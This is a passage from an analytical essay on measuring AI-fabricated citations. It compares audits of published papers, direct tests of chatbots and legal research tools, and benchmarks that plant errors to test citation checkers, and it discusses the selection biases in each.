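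Converting the two rates to the same unit makes the comparison fairer. Topaz and his colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly one reference in 10,000, or 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is about 27 times as high.

Much of the gap probably exists because the audit checked only references with PubMed numbers. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so a reference to it should have one only by mistake, for instance if a chatbot makes up a number or a publisher's software attaches the number of a similar paper. The audit therefore skipped the references most likely to be fabricated. A reader made this argument in a comment below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

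This exclusion could in principle explain the entire gap. A million references would include 2,700 fabrications at Zhao and colleagues' rate and about 100 at Topaz's. About 227,000 of the million would have no identifier. If the other 2,600 fabrications were all in that group, 1.1% of the references without identifiers would be fabricated, which is plausible.

The audit may also have missed fabrications among the references it did check. The researchers tested their method on 500 records to estimate what share of the references it flagged were really fabricated (its precision), but they did not estimate what share of fabricated references it flagged (its recall). They also used AI to separate fabrications from formatting problems, and Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that their letter left out considerable detail about how they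 did it.

Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central includes any ordinary errors that have become more common since 2022, and they can't point to 8,140 specific references they know are fabricated. Topaz's count is the safer minimum. Zhao's estimate is probably closer to the true total, but it could be some way off.

Running Zhao and colleagues' title search on the papers that contain Topaz's 4,046 references could narrow this uncertainty. If the search left only 80% of those references unmatched, it would probably be missing some other fabrications too.

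The two groups agree much more closely about the trend, and both found that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024. By Topaz's count, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. A rule that misses most fabrications can still reveal an increase, provided it misses about the same proportion every year. But Topaz and his colleagues could not tell how much of the increase was due to AI. They also mention intentional misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes.

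Topaz's audit also shows that a list of corrected papers would miss most cases. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers, which means they had acted on about 45. Some of the papers were only weeks old at the time, so that number will presumably grow.

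The papers on such a list may not be typical either. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that when such references are incidental to the findings, a correction may be more proportionate than a retraction. Two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued in *The Lancet* for retracting any paper with a fabricated reference. If most publishers take Topaz's view, a database of retractions will consist largely of the worst papers, even if publishers find every affected paper.

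The audit found a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. The researchers give their other rates per paper, and review articles usually cite more works. If the 57% is also per paper, longer reference lists could explain it without any difference in the rate per reference.

### The NeurIPS taxonomy

GPTZero, a Canadian company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its software flagged references it couldn't verify, and its staff then checked them. The company published a list of 100 invented references in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned.

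Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by type.

| Type | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Nothing corresponds to a real work | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details mixed, such as real authors with a false title | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working link or identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
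| Placeholder | Unfinished text, such as "Firstname Lastname" for the author | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | A plausible title that doesn't exist | 1 |

The list contains only references that GPTZero's software flagged and its staff confirmed, so it may not support Ansari's conclusion that AI systems mostly invent references from scratch. A completely fabricated reference is presumably the easiest kind to flag, while one with a real title and a wrong author could be missed. If GPTZero caught 90% of total fabrications and 50% of partial ones, the true numbers would be about 73 and 54. These percentages are guesses, but nobody has published better ones for this scan.

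Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined more than one type of deception. This result was inevitable because Ansari gave each reference both a primary and a secondary type. The most common secondary type was semantic hallucination, which mainly means that an invented title sounded plausible.

The types also overlap. Ansari's definition of a total fabrication requires a fake identifier, but one example combines invented details with a working arXiv number. Ansari coded the list alone, and a second coder might have reached quite different totals.

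One of the 66 may not have originated with the chatbot that the NeurIPS author used. Ansari found the same false reference in an early version of another preprint and suggests that a model learned it from there, but an author could also have copied it by hand.

### Two audits by researchers in the field

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) looked for fabrications in 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021. The researchers picked out 464 candidates, searched for each by hand and confirmed only 30 fabricated references, in 14 papers. Most of the other candidates were ordinary mistakes, acceptable variations or faults in the publisher's records.

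Of the 30, 13 were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors, and a program that matched only titles would have accepted all of them. If the same proportions held across arXiv, the rate there would be more than twice Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

That extrapolation would be rash, because the search was more likely to find hybrids of this kind than wholly invented papers. Denny and colleagues looked for suspicious author lists among all 39,620 references that matched a paper in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society. Of the 73,968 references that matched nothing there, they looked for missing titles only in the 904 that seemed to cite a computing-education venue, so they could easily have missed invented papers from other fields. Their sample probably overstates the share of hybrids, much as GPTZero's overstates the share of total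 fabrications.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. Their program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. They checked each paper by hand only until they found one bad reference, which saved work but left the total number of bad references unknown. They confirmed at least one in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

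Papers with more flagged references were more likely to be affected. Of the 77 papers with four or more flagged references, 59 (77%) had at least one that was actually bad, compared with only 5% of the 2,256 papers with a single flag. Sakai and colleagues therefore recommend further checks when a program flags three or four references in the same paper. A conference that checked only papers with at least four flags would have found bad references in most of them, but it would have missed 236 of the 295 affected papers. The papers it caught would also make it look as if affected papers usually contain many bad references.

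The rates from all these audits vary about tenfold.

| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one bad reference | Main restriction on what it could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, early 2026 | 0.36% | References with an identifier |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | References that its software flagged |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.61% | Titles with no close match |
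| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium (computing education), 2026 | 2.3% | Author errors in ACM papers, or missing titles from the field's own venues |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | 3.7% | References that mention ACL conferences or arXiv |

The rates in this table may differ partly because the checks differed, so we shouldn't use them to rank fields by carelessness. The rate for EMNLP is more than three times the rate for NeurIPS, though the two conferences attract many of the same kinds of researcher. Sakai and colleagues counted a reference as bad if they found a similar paper but at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, were wrong. GPTZero may have let some of those references pass. A fair comparison would require running the same check on both conferences.

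The rate for a single conference can also depend on very few authors. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, but 13 of the 17 were in four papers.

### What these audits miss

All of these audits check whether the cited work exists, and some also check whether its details are right, but none checks whether the work supports the claim it is cited for. They would therefore miss a correctly referenced work whose content was misrepresented.

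Zhao and colleagues describe such misrepresentations as more prevalent than invented titles, and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the "bigger and more important problem". They may well be right, but the audits provide no evidence either way. Anyone measuring the problem would need a baseline from before language models, because people have long misrepresented their sources. Denny and colleagues mention an earlier study of computing education that found authors misrepresenting the work they cited.

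AI may also influence which real papers people cite. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in invented references had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references that appeared alongside the invented ones also tended to name prominent authors. No audit would count a citation of a real, relevant paper as an error, even if the author cited it only because a chatbot is biased towards famous names.

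An audit of finished papers also cannot find the errors that authors removed before submitting them. Marie Atallah, who wrote the bowel surgery article, told Retraction Watch that she had used AI among other tools, and that each round of redrafting introduced non-existent sources. She deleted some and kept others to check later, then sent the journal the wrong draft. Waite could count the 12 that reached print, but not the ones Atallah had deleted.

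## Tests that sample a model's answers directly

Researchers who test a chatbot directly choose the questions in advance, keep every answer and check each one. Their counts therefore include errors that an ordinary user would have deleted or missed.

Selection bias can still occur if researchers drop questions after seeing the answers, or check only the answers that look suspicious. They can avoid both with some discipline, but the bias that comes from choosing the questions is harder to avoid.

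### Invented references in six literature reviews

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to write six short literature reviews with at least 20 references each. The reviews covered three mental disorders: major depression, which has a huge research literature; binge eating disorder, which has a smaller one; and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance), which has the smallest. For each disorder, one prompt asked for a general overview and another for a review of digital treatments.

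GPT-4o produced 176 references. The researchers looked for each one on Google Scholar, then in several other databases, and finally in the cited journal issue. They accepted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched an actual publication, even if other details were wrong. They found that 35 (19.9%) were invented.

| Disorder | General overview | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
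|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |
| All | 17 of 102 (17%) | 18 of 74 (24%) | 20% |

The rate of inventions differed clearly between disorders, which fits the theory that a model invents more when its training data contained less research on the topic. The narrower prompt made a statistically significant difference only for binge eating disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder it produced a lower rate, so the study doesn't show that specialised requests generally lead to more inventions.

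These results are less certain than 176 references might suggest. The significance tests treat each reference as a separate observation, but all the references in a review came from a single answer, and one bad answer can contain many fabricated references. The 46% figure comes from one review. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once and acknowledge that a second run could have given different rates.

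Of the 141 real references, 64 had at least one wrong detail, most often the DOI. GPT-4o also supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real papers on unrelated subjects. A reader who only checked that the link worked would have accepted all 21.

### How the choice of questions affects the rate

The 19.9% depends on which disorders the researchers picked. If we write wₖ for topic k's share of the references in a test and rₖ for the rate of invention on that topic, the overall rate is:

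measured rate = Σₖ wₖrₖ

If 90% of the references had been about depression and 10% about body dysmorphic disorder, and the rate for each disorder had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 8%. With the proportions reversed, it would have been about 27%, even though GPT-4o would be equally reliable in both cases.

Choosing test questions creates a milder selection problem than compiling a case record, where an error's chance of inclusion depends on the error itself. Researchers who fix their questions in advance don't know which ones the model will get wrong. They also know each topic's share of the questions, so anyone with the error rate for each topic can calculate the overall rate for a different mix.

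Older tests give some idea of how much this matters. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had two models write short papers on 42 topics, from the purpose of Stonehenge to the health effects of e-cigarettes. According to Linardon and colleagues, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented. They also cite a 2024 test by Mugaanyi and others, in which GPT-3.5 invented 27% of its references in the natural sciences and 23% in the humanities. GPT-3.5's rate was about half as high in this second test, which used different topics, prompts and checkers.

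GPT-4's 18% in 2023 and GPT-4o's 19.9% in 2025 therefore don't show that OpenAI had made no progress. The later test used three psychiatric topics, two of which the researchers chose because they were less familiar. On depression alone, the rate was 6%.

Researchers can't always say how their topics compare with the ones people ask about. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested ten topics in intensive care for brain injuries and similar emergencies, all picked by one expert. The researchers warn that they did not balance the topics by how much evidence existed on each, and treat the differences in results between topics as a hypothesis for others to test.

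### Legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, the best-known test of legal AI, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which here means that the software searches a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then passes them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4 without a database.

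They put together 202 questions, writing or adapting 162 themselves and copying the other 40 word for word from existing sets:

- 80 on general legal research, including some from practice bar exams
- 70 on law that differs between courts or has recently changed
- 22 that contained a false assumption, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

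The researchers registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so that nobody could suspect them of picking the questions that produced the worst answers. They reworded a few afterwards to get more factual answers, but leaving out the reworded questions made little difference to the results.

People with legal expertise graded each answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, an answer would count as hallucinated if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the true claim that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. An answer that gave no source or didn't address the question counted as incomplete.

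To check the grading, a fourth person graded a random sample of 48 answers without seeing the original grades. The two sets of grades agreed 85% of the time, differing on about seven answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement). So graders also miss or misjudge some errors, though far fewer than a reader who checks nothing.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
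|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same headline rate only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a complete answer. In the last column, which divides hallucinated answers by the total of hallucinated and accurate ones, Ask Practical Law AI is level with Westlaw. GPT-4's rate was 43%, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) in LLRX, an online journal about legal research. All three specialised tools had lower rates, but when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, Magesh and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that they were more trustworthy than GPT-4. The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to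 hedge unless absolutely necessary.

These rates are per answer, and a longer answer has more room for a mistake. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's and its error rate per word had stayed the same, about 26% of them would have contained an error (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). By this rough calculation, length accounts for a little over half of the gap between the two tools.

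### Real cases with the wrong holding

The headline rates don't separate invented sources from real sources that fail to support a claim. Magesh and colleagues also published 20 examples with explanations, and none involves an invented case. In the closest example, Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules.

Most of the other examples misstate a real legal authority. Westlaw's tool said the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, when the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. By contrast, 53% of the errors in LawDistrict's count of court cases were invented citations, though at least some of those came from general chatbots with no legal database.

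The researchers presumably picked examples that were serious and easy to explain, so these are not a random sample. Still, if the tools had invented many cases, it would be odd to leave them out, because invented cases are what most lawyers worry about. The researchers also say that the tools only "occasionally" produced text that strayed far from the retrieved documents.

Each tool lists the documents it found, so the researchers could compare them with the answer to find the causes of errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, and faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw. An error could have more than one cause. A tool that starts with real documents is less likely to invent a case, but it can still misread one.

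Some of these errors would be very hard for a lawyer to catch. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases marked as bad law but left the bad law in the answer. If so, lawyers would have had no citation to check for the claims most likely to be false.

### "Hallucination-free" tools

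Before the test, some companies had claimed that their tools never made such mistakes. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said that its assistant "does not make up facts". A single counterexample refutes such claims, even if the test questions were unrepresentative.

Whether an answer disproves the claim that a tool is "hallucination-free" depends on the definition of that term. When a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. This disproves the claim if "hallucination-free" means that the citation supports the answer, but not if it means only that the link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet the second definition by linking to *Brown v. Board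 of Education* in response to every question.

Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025. If the report was accurate and those citations had links, even the narrow version of LexisNexis's promise was false.

Claims about rates are harder to refute. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". The 33% in the test doesn't disprove this, because it is a rate for the researchers' questions. If only one in a hundred of lawyers' real questions were like these, and the tool never went wrong on the others, its overall rate would be 0.33%. This seems far-fetched, since the tool also did badly on general questions of the kind lawyers ask every day. A better defence is that the executive seems to have meant only invented cases, statutes and regulations, which may have been rare.

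Charlotin's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, published in LLRX, traces how the companies' marketing changed. LexisNexis changed the title of a blog post from "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to one that promised "Trustworthy" citations, though the old wording is still in the web address. Several other companies also dropped or softened their claims. Charlotin found fewer such claims than he had expected. Harvey, one of the earliest legal AI companies, seems never to have promised error-free answers, and in 2024 it published a benchmark of its own tool's hallucinations.

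Court cases can also supply counterexamples, but they are often harder to interpret. One lawyer, whom a court fined $3,500, said he had relied on LexisNexis's assurances about Lexis+ AI. An Australian lawyer in Charlotin's database had used both ChatGPT and CourtAid, whose makers claimed to have eliminated the potential for hallucination, so we can't be sure which tool produced the errors. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers are increasingly naming specific legal tools when errors are discovered. They may be right, but a lawyer facing sanctions has an obvious reason to blame the software. In a direct test, the researchers know which tool they used and have a copy of its output.

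### Out-of-date rates

Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterwards. In June 2026, UNC Law Library was still citing the range of 17% to 33% as the rate at which RAG tools hallucinate. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions of the products. Charlotin calls people who cite the study against the vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". He says legal tools and general models are both much better now, including at avoiding invented legal material, but gives no new error rate.

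He is surely right that nobody should quote 33% as the current rate for Westlaw. A counterexample stays valid longer than a rate, though. Lexis+ AI gave a false answer about Judge Wilgarten, and that will remain true even if the latest version handles the question perfectly. If LexisNexis repeated its old claim about a new version, somebody would have to look for a new counterexample.

Repeating the same test on each new version of a model may not measure progress, because a company may train its model on questions it has already seen. The model would then do better on the test without doing better on other questions. Publishing the questions makes this easier, and so does typing them into the company's own website, which is the only way to test some of these tools. Magesh and colleagues kept a random half of their questions private for this reason. That protects against training on the published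 half, but the companies had already received all 202 questions during testing.

### News questions from real searches

Researchers can also start from questions people really ask. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. The study used 30 news questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages.

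At the broadcasters, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sources and context, for opinion presented as fact, and for slanted wording that the assistant had added. A problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader or had a similarly serious effect. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

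| | Share of answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any problem | 45% |
| Sources | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Context | 14% |
| Gemini, any problem | 76% |
| Copilot, any problem | 37% |
| ChatGPT, any problem | 36% |
| Perplexity, any problem | 30% |

The 45% is therefore not a rate of fabrication, because a true answer that gave no sources could count. The 20% for accuracy is closer to one, but it includes outdated facts as well as invented ones. Gemini also raised the total by a lot, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for the others.

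For one of those answers, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France programme as if it were serious news, altered the quotation, and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. A reader who trusted Radio France might well have believed the answer, and probably wouldn't have reported it.

The results also depended on the choice of questions. Excluding problems with sources, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host matches in the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Each of the 30 questions counted equally, although people presumably search for some far more often than others.

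In some ways the test was easier than ordinary use. The organisers had to settle the questions well in advance, so fewer of them concerned breaking news, which AI assistants handle badly. The organisers also favoured stories that many of the broadcasters had covered, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test. But in each prompt the organisers told the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most people don't do and which may have caused some of the problems with sources.

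The journalists who graded the answers had an interest in the result, since their employers compete with AI assistants for readers and the report calls for tighter control over how AI companies use news. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one over another, but not from judging all of them harshly. Project teams at each broadcaster checked every significant problem the journalists flagged. This would have removed some false alarms, but it would not have uncovered many problems the journalists missed.

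The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier, and the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. The assistants also refused fewer questions. They refused 3% in the first round and 17 of 3,113 (about 0.5%) across all the broadcasters in the second. If the questions they refused in the first round were mostly hard ones, the assistants improved slightly more than the drop from 51% to 37% indicates.

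The free version of ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the report appeared in October 2025, so the report's rates for ChatGPT are for a version that most users no longer had.

### Sampling from real use

The 30 news questions came from search engines, and people may ask a chatbot different things. A random sample of the chatbot's conversations with users would solve this problem. The developer could have people check the answers users received, or put the same prompts to a new model before releasing it. Either way, common questions would count for more than rare ones, which is appropriate for estimating how often users get a false answer.

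Outsiders can't easily sample the questions lawyers typically ask AI tools because, as Magesh and colleagues note, only the companies know what those questions are. The researchers therefore made their own questions difficult on purpose, and say their figures are not meant to estimate the error rate across all legal queries. They wanted to find out whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucination, and hard questions test that better than typical ones.

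Even a perfect sample of real prompts would go out of date, because what people ask a tool depends partly on how often it is wrong. If lawyers read that a tool is bad at recent changes in the law, they may stop asking about those changes. The tool's overall error rate would then fall even though the tool had not improved. If the tool does improve and lawyers ask it harder questions as a result, its error rate could rise.

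### Why tests and published text give such different rates

Linardon and colleagues found that a fifth of GPT-4o's references were invented. Zhao and colleagues' audit, described earlier, put the figure for arXiv papers at 0.39% in August 2025, about a fiftieth of that. Both figures could be right, because authors find most references themselves and remove some of the bad ones a chatbot gives them.

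The rate of invented references in published papers is roughly a × r × s, where a is the share of references that come from AI, r is the share of those that are invented, and s is the share of inventions that survive until publication. If r were 19.9%, a × s would have to be about 2% to give a published rate of 0.39%. That could mean that 2% of references came from AI and nobody removed any inventions, or that 20% came from AI and authors removed nine tenths of the inventions, and we can't tell which from the two rates alone.

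There is also no reason to think r is the same in both settings. Scientists may use newer models that search the web, or ask about subjects with a larger literature, and either would make r lower than in the test. Real use can also make r higher. In all three tests described in detail here, the researchers started a new conversation for each question, whereas people often ask for one revision after another. Marie Atallah said that repeated revisions were how invented references got into her bowel surgery article.

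Users also decide when to rely on an answer, which can change the pattern of errors as well as their number. Suppose psychiatrists who use GPT-4o catch 90% of its invented references on depression, because they know that research well, but only 50% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. At the rates Linardon and colleagues found, they would miss about 0.6 invented references for every 100 references GPT-4o supplied on depression, and 14.5 for every 100 on body dysmorphic disorder. The model invents references about five times as often on the less familiar topic, but published inventions would be about 24 times as common.

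## Measuring how many errors checkers miss

To measure what share of errors a checker misses, a researcher needs to know the total number of errors, which is easy if the researcher planted them.

Suppose a researcher plants 50 false citations in a stack of briefs that already contains real errors. Checkers find 20 of the planted errors and 12 of the real ones. They caught 40% of the planted errors, so if they caught the same share of the real ones, there were 12/0.4 = 30 real errors, and they missed 18.

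This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the chatbots' errors are subtler than the planted ones, and checkers catch only 20% of them, there were 60 real errors. Chance adds more uncertainty. Finding 20 of the 50 planted errors is compatible with a true detection rate of about 28% to 54%, which by itself puts the estimate between 22 and 43. Somebody also has to confirm that the 12 really are errors. If three turn out to be fine, the estimate drops to 22 or 23.

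### Peer reviewers

In 2008, Schroter and colleagues published an experiment in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* that used planted errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they took three reports of medical trials, removed the authors' names, added nine major errors and asked 607 peer reviewers to take part. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

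The reviewers also differed a lot. If each had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, independently of the others, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) would be about 1.4 errors. For the paper with the lowest average, it was 1.9. Some reviewers must therefore have been more careful or more skilled than others. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* mentions several studies with planted errors in which no reviewer found every error and some found none.

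We shouldn't use the 30% as the detection rate for invented references. The planted errors were serious flaws in medical trials, which reviewers are supposed to look for, whereas many reviewers never check a reference list. The papers were also written by people, and we don't seem to have a comparable figure for AI-written text. The detection rate there might be lower, because the text reads smoothly even where it is wrong.

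### The Princeton benchmark

Software is easier to test than people because it can be run on hundreds of excerpts. For their benchmark of legal citation checkers, Liu and colleagues at Princeton started with 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They split the briefs into short excerpts, picked 1,000 and planted errors in half of them. Another 300 excerpts came from an earlier study in which language models had tried to state the main holding of a real case. Liu and colleagues checked these 300 against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

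The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false in one of five ways:

- Non-existent citations (158), which lead to no case because the researchers changed the volume, the page or the name of the law report to something implausible
- Mismatched names (189), which combine the name of one real case with the reference for another
- Wrong page numbers (177), which point to the right case but the wrong page
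- Misquotes (167), in which the researchers replaced one or two words of a real quotation with synonyms
- Misrepresentations (416), which cite a real case for something it doesn't support

The researchers tested five AI models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model could take up to 30 steps per excerpt, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of US court opinions), searching the web or the text of an opinion.

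| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 90% | 90% | 97% | 58% |
| Mismatched name | 97% | 85% | 84% | 94% | 53% |
| Wrong page number | 18% | 16% | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Misquote | 83% | 67% | 39% | 33% | 33% |
| Misrepresentation | 84% | 56% | 53% | 50% | 54% |

GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the planted errors overall (another version of the paper gives 84.4%). This average depends on which kinds of errors the researchers chose to plant. Without the incorrect page numbers, it would have been about 11 percentage points higher.

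All five models did badly on page numbers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explain that free databases often leave out the official page numbers. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could easily catch most of these errors. So the chance of detection depends on what the checker can access as well as on the error. Without the agent's tools, GPT-5 couldn't look anything up, and it caught only 63.1% of the errors.

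Detection also depends on effort. Even with the tools, GPT-5 ran out of steps on 36.7% of the excerpts, which caused a quarter of the analysed misses. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000.

### How realistic the planted errors were

The 100% detection rate for non-existent citations is probably too high for real filings. It appears to come from only 31 test errors, so the true rate could easily be in the low nineties. An implausible volume number is also easier to catch than the citations a chatbot invents, which usually look plausible. The citation for *Varghese*, for example, led to a real page containing a different case.

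The planted misquotes, on the other hand, may be harder to catch than real ones. The false quotation from *Heckert* in the *Noland* brief used words that don't appear in the case, so a simple search would expose it. But to notice a planted swap of "falls within" for "resides within", a checker has to compare the quotation word by word.

The misrepresentations are the most realistic errors in the benchmark, because language models made about 258 of the 416. However, each of these model-made mistakes appears in an excerpt with a single claim about a single case, and 86% of such excerpts are wrong, so a model that labeled all of them wrong would be correct 86% of the time.

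The researchers also planted no errors in citations that CourtListener couldn't find, which made up about a tenth of those in their briefs. This was reasonable, because checkers struggle with such citations even when they are correct. But chatbots can misquote or misrepresent those cases too, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often a checker would notice. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not fully apply to real filings, and they consider the benchmark easier than the real task.

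The five Princeton categories leave out some kinds of error. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* sorts legal fabrications into eight types, roughly from the easiest to detect to the hardest. The last type, which the Princeton categories don't cover, is a citation of a real article or case that itself relies on an invented authority. A checker who opened the article would find that it exists and says what the brief claims, and would have to check the article's own sources to find the problem.

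Detection rates may also go out of date as chatbots change. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, with a median of more than 500 citations in other documents. For GPT-4o, the median was as low as 105. Obscure cases are more likely to be missing from free databases, so errors about them are harder to catch.

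### What this means for the court record

Going by LawDistrict's counts, court filings contain more misrepresentations than invented cases if an invented case is more than about twice as likely as a misrepresentation to enter the record. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 was 1.2 times as likely to catch a non-existent citation as it was to catch a misrepresentation. The ratios for the other models ranged from 1.1 to just under 2.

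So the benchmark doesn't support a large correction to the court record. But the software tries to read the cited opinions, which a busy judge often won't do, so the ratio for judges is probably higher. That ratio would be hard to measure directly, because planting false citations in a live case would deceive the court. Researchers could instead give law clerks old briefs with planted errors, though clerks who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than usual.

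The agent also flagged more than ten citation mistakes that nobody had planted, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". Lawyers had made them years before ChatGPT. The researchers at first counted these as false alarms because they had assumed the original briefs were correct. If the same mistake appeared in a brief from 2026, a reader might well attribute it to a chatbot.

### False alarms when errors are rare

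A checker can catch every error by flagging everything, so its detection rate means little without its rate of false alarms. In the Princeton test, 47.6% of GPT-5's flags were correct, compared with between 15% and 28% for the other four models.

Many false alarms concerned real cases missing from CourtListener. The test excerpts contained 129 correct citations to such cases, and Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66% of them. This makes its 97% detection rate for non-existent citations less impressive, since it seems to have treated almost anything it couldn't find as fake. GPT-5 flagged 24%. It often looked elsewhere before flagging a citation, and confirmed one from a PDF on a university's website.

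Badalova and Mayr found a similar trade-off in tools that check academic references. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand, classing 71 as good and 33 as bad, and then ran five tools on them.

| Tool | Bad references flagged, out of 33 | Good references flagged, out of 71 | Chance of flagging a bad reference, relative to a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 times |
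| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 times |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 times |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 times |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 times |

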